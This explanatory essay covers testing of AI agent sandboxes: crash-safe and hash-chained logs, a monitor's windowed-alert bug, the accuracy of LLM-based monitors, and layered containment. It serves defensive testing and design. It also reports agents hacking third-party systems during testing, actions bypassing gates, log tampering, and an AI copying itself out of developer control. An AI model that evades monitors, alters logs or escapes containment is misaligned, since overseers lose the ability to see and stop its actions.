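Logs are supposed to show what an agent did, including anything the sandbox failed to prevent. A formal model of a log can be a simple list. Each action adds one record to the end, and nothing changes or removes earlier records. A tester can run a real logging program alongside this list and compare the two.

A real logging program is more complicated because it sends records to another computer and has to survive crashes. Suppose it saves each record to its own disk first, sends it to a log server, and deletes its copy when the server confirms receipt. A test crashes it at a bad moment:

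| Step | What the logging program does | Log on the server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends records of actions 1 and 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | Crashes before the confirmation arrives | 1, 2 |
| 3 | Restarts, finds 1 and 2 still on disk, and sends them again | 1, 2, 1, 2 |
| 4 | Sends a record of action 3 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 |

The model's list is 1, 2, 3, so the test fails. An investigator reading the server's log might conclude that an agent made a payment twice. The programmers can fix this by numbering the records and having the server ignore any record whose number it already holds.

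The next test crashes the computer after the gate allows action 4 but before the logging program saves the record. The agent has then taken an action that is missing from the log. To prevent this, the gate can wait until the record is on disk before it allows the action. But then a crash between those two steps leaves a record of an action that never happened. When the action affects an outside system, neither order guarantees that the log matches the actions.

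The model therefore has to be less strict about crashes, as ShardStore's was. One solution is to write two records, an intention before the action and a result after it. The tests then check that an intention was recorded before every action. If an intention has no result, the action may or may not have happened, and an investigator can look into it. The tests also check that when nothing crashes, every allowed action takes place and has both records. Without this second check, a system that recorded intentions but never let the agent do anything would pass.

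Crashes are rare in ordinary operation, but a tester can trigger one at any step. A run of 30 steps has 30 places for one crash and 435 pairs of places for two, so the tester can try them all. The tester also needs a separate record of what happened, such as a list of the files the operating system opened. If the test compares the log only with the gate's records, it will miss any action that bypassed the gate, because neither will include it.

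Someone might also alter a log deliberately. Singh and colleagues include attacks on the evidence itself in their list of threats to AI sandboxes. A common protection is to store a short fingerprint with each record, computed from that record and the fingerprint before it:

*fingerprint(n) = hash(fingerprint(n − 1), record(n))*

If each log record includes a fingerprint of the record before it, changing an old record changes every later fingerprint. A tester can change, delete or swap records in a sample log and check that the verifier reports each alteration. The tests should include removing the last few records, because the shorter log is still consistent. To detect that removal, the verifier needs a copy of the latest fingerprint, stored somewhere the agent can't write.

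### Alerts and failures

A monitor that applies exact rules can also have a model. Suppose the monitor should raise an alert whenever the gate denies an agent five requests within 60 seconds. At each denial, the model counts the agent's denials over the past 60 seconds. The production monitor saves work by keeping a single counter and resetting it at the start of each minute.

An agent receives denials at 12:00:50, 12:00:55, 12:01:05, 12:01:10 and 12:01:15. The formal model raises an alert because all five fall within 25 seconds. The production monitor counts by calendar minute, so it finds two denials in the first minute and three in the second, and raises no alert. Bursts with this spacing cross the start of a minute about four times in ten, so a test generator that produces bursts will expose the bug almost immediately. A generator that scattered denials evenly over a day might hardly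 ever put five close enough together to test the rule.

The model should also define what happens when a component fails, such as whether the agent continues unsupervised or waits if the monitor stops responding. The tester can then make each component slow, silent or full and check whether the system behaves as the model specifies. Shaw's tests of Oathpost show why failure behaviour needs defining, since a hook that failed on enormous numbers left the decision to the coding agent's own settings.

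### Whether the monitor's judgement is any good

These tests establish that records reach the monitor and that its alerts reach a person. If the monitor is a language model that estimates how suspicious an agent's actions are, the accuracy of those estimates needs a different kind of test. If the surrounding software delivers every record but the model recognises only 70 per cent of harmful sessions, the system misses the other 30 per cent, and better logging won't fix that.

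As with a learned content filter, testing a monitor's judgement requires examples that people have labelled, and the results don't show how the monitor would perform against an agent that adapts to it. The examples should include harmless sessions, to measure false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of a million sessions a day produces 10,000 false alarms daily, and staff will soon stop reading them.

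Some security policy is moving towards relying more on monitors. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof, building on Kurt Gödel's logic, that it says supports a move to securing AI systems through continuous monitoring and updating. Frequent updates would make long test runs less useful than they are now, and would make it more useful to have checks that give a complete answer for each version, such as bounded proofs and exhaustive tests of small parts.

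### Capable agents inside the sandbox

Most software in a sandbox repeatedly makes the same few kinds of request, but a capable AI agent that keeps trying after a refusal may reach cases that the developers didn't anticipate and their input generators didn't produce. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, cites disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked third-party systems during testing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that agents might try to exploit weaknesses in the environments where they run. It ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and suggests that AI-written code could make this practical on a large scale.

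Adding layers helps less if they tend to fail together, as Knight and Leveson's programs did. For example, one bug in the Linux kernel may defeat two filters that both rely on it. An agent that gets past the first layer can also make many attempts on the second. The chance of stopping it then depends on whether a monitor detects the first failure and how quickly a person or an automatic rule shuts the agent down. Testers can check this by disabling one layer and measuring how long the alert and the shutdown take.

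A simpler boundary leaves fewer cases to test or prove. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities for running AI models that would withstand the most advanced government attackers. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts that communicate through formally verified protocols. It also uses data diodes, which physically limit data to one direction. Engineers don't have to test millions of message sequences to find out whether a diode can send data backwards, but they still have to check that no other cable connects the two sides.

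How much of this is worth paying for depends on the threat. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* observes that secure infrastructure is a public good whatever happens with AI, so AI safety is not a special reason to build it. But it argues that superintelligent AI could justify much more protection than ordinary threats do. For example, securing the power grid to that standard might make a takeover harder for an AI system that had copied itself out of its developer's control.
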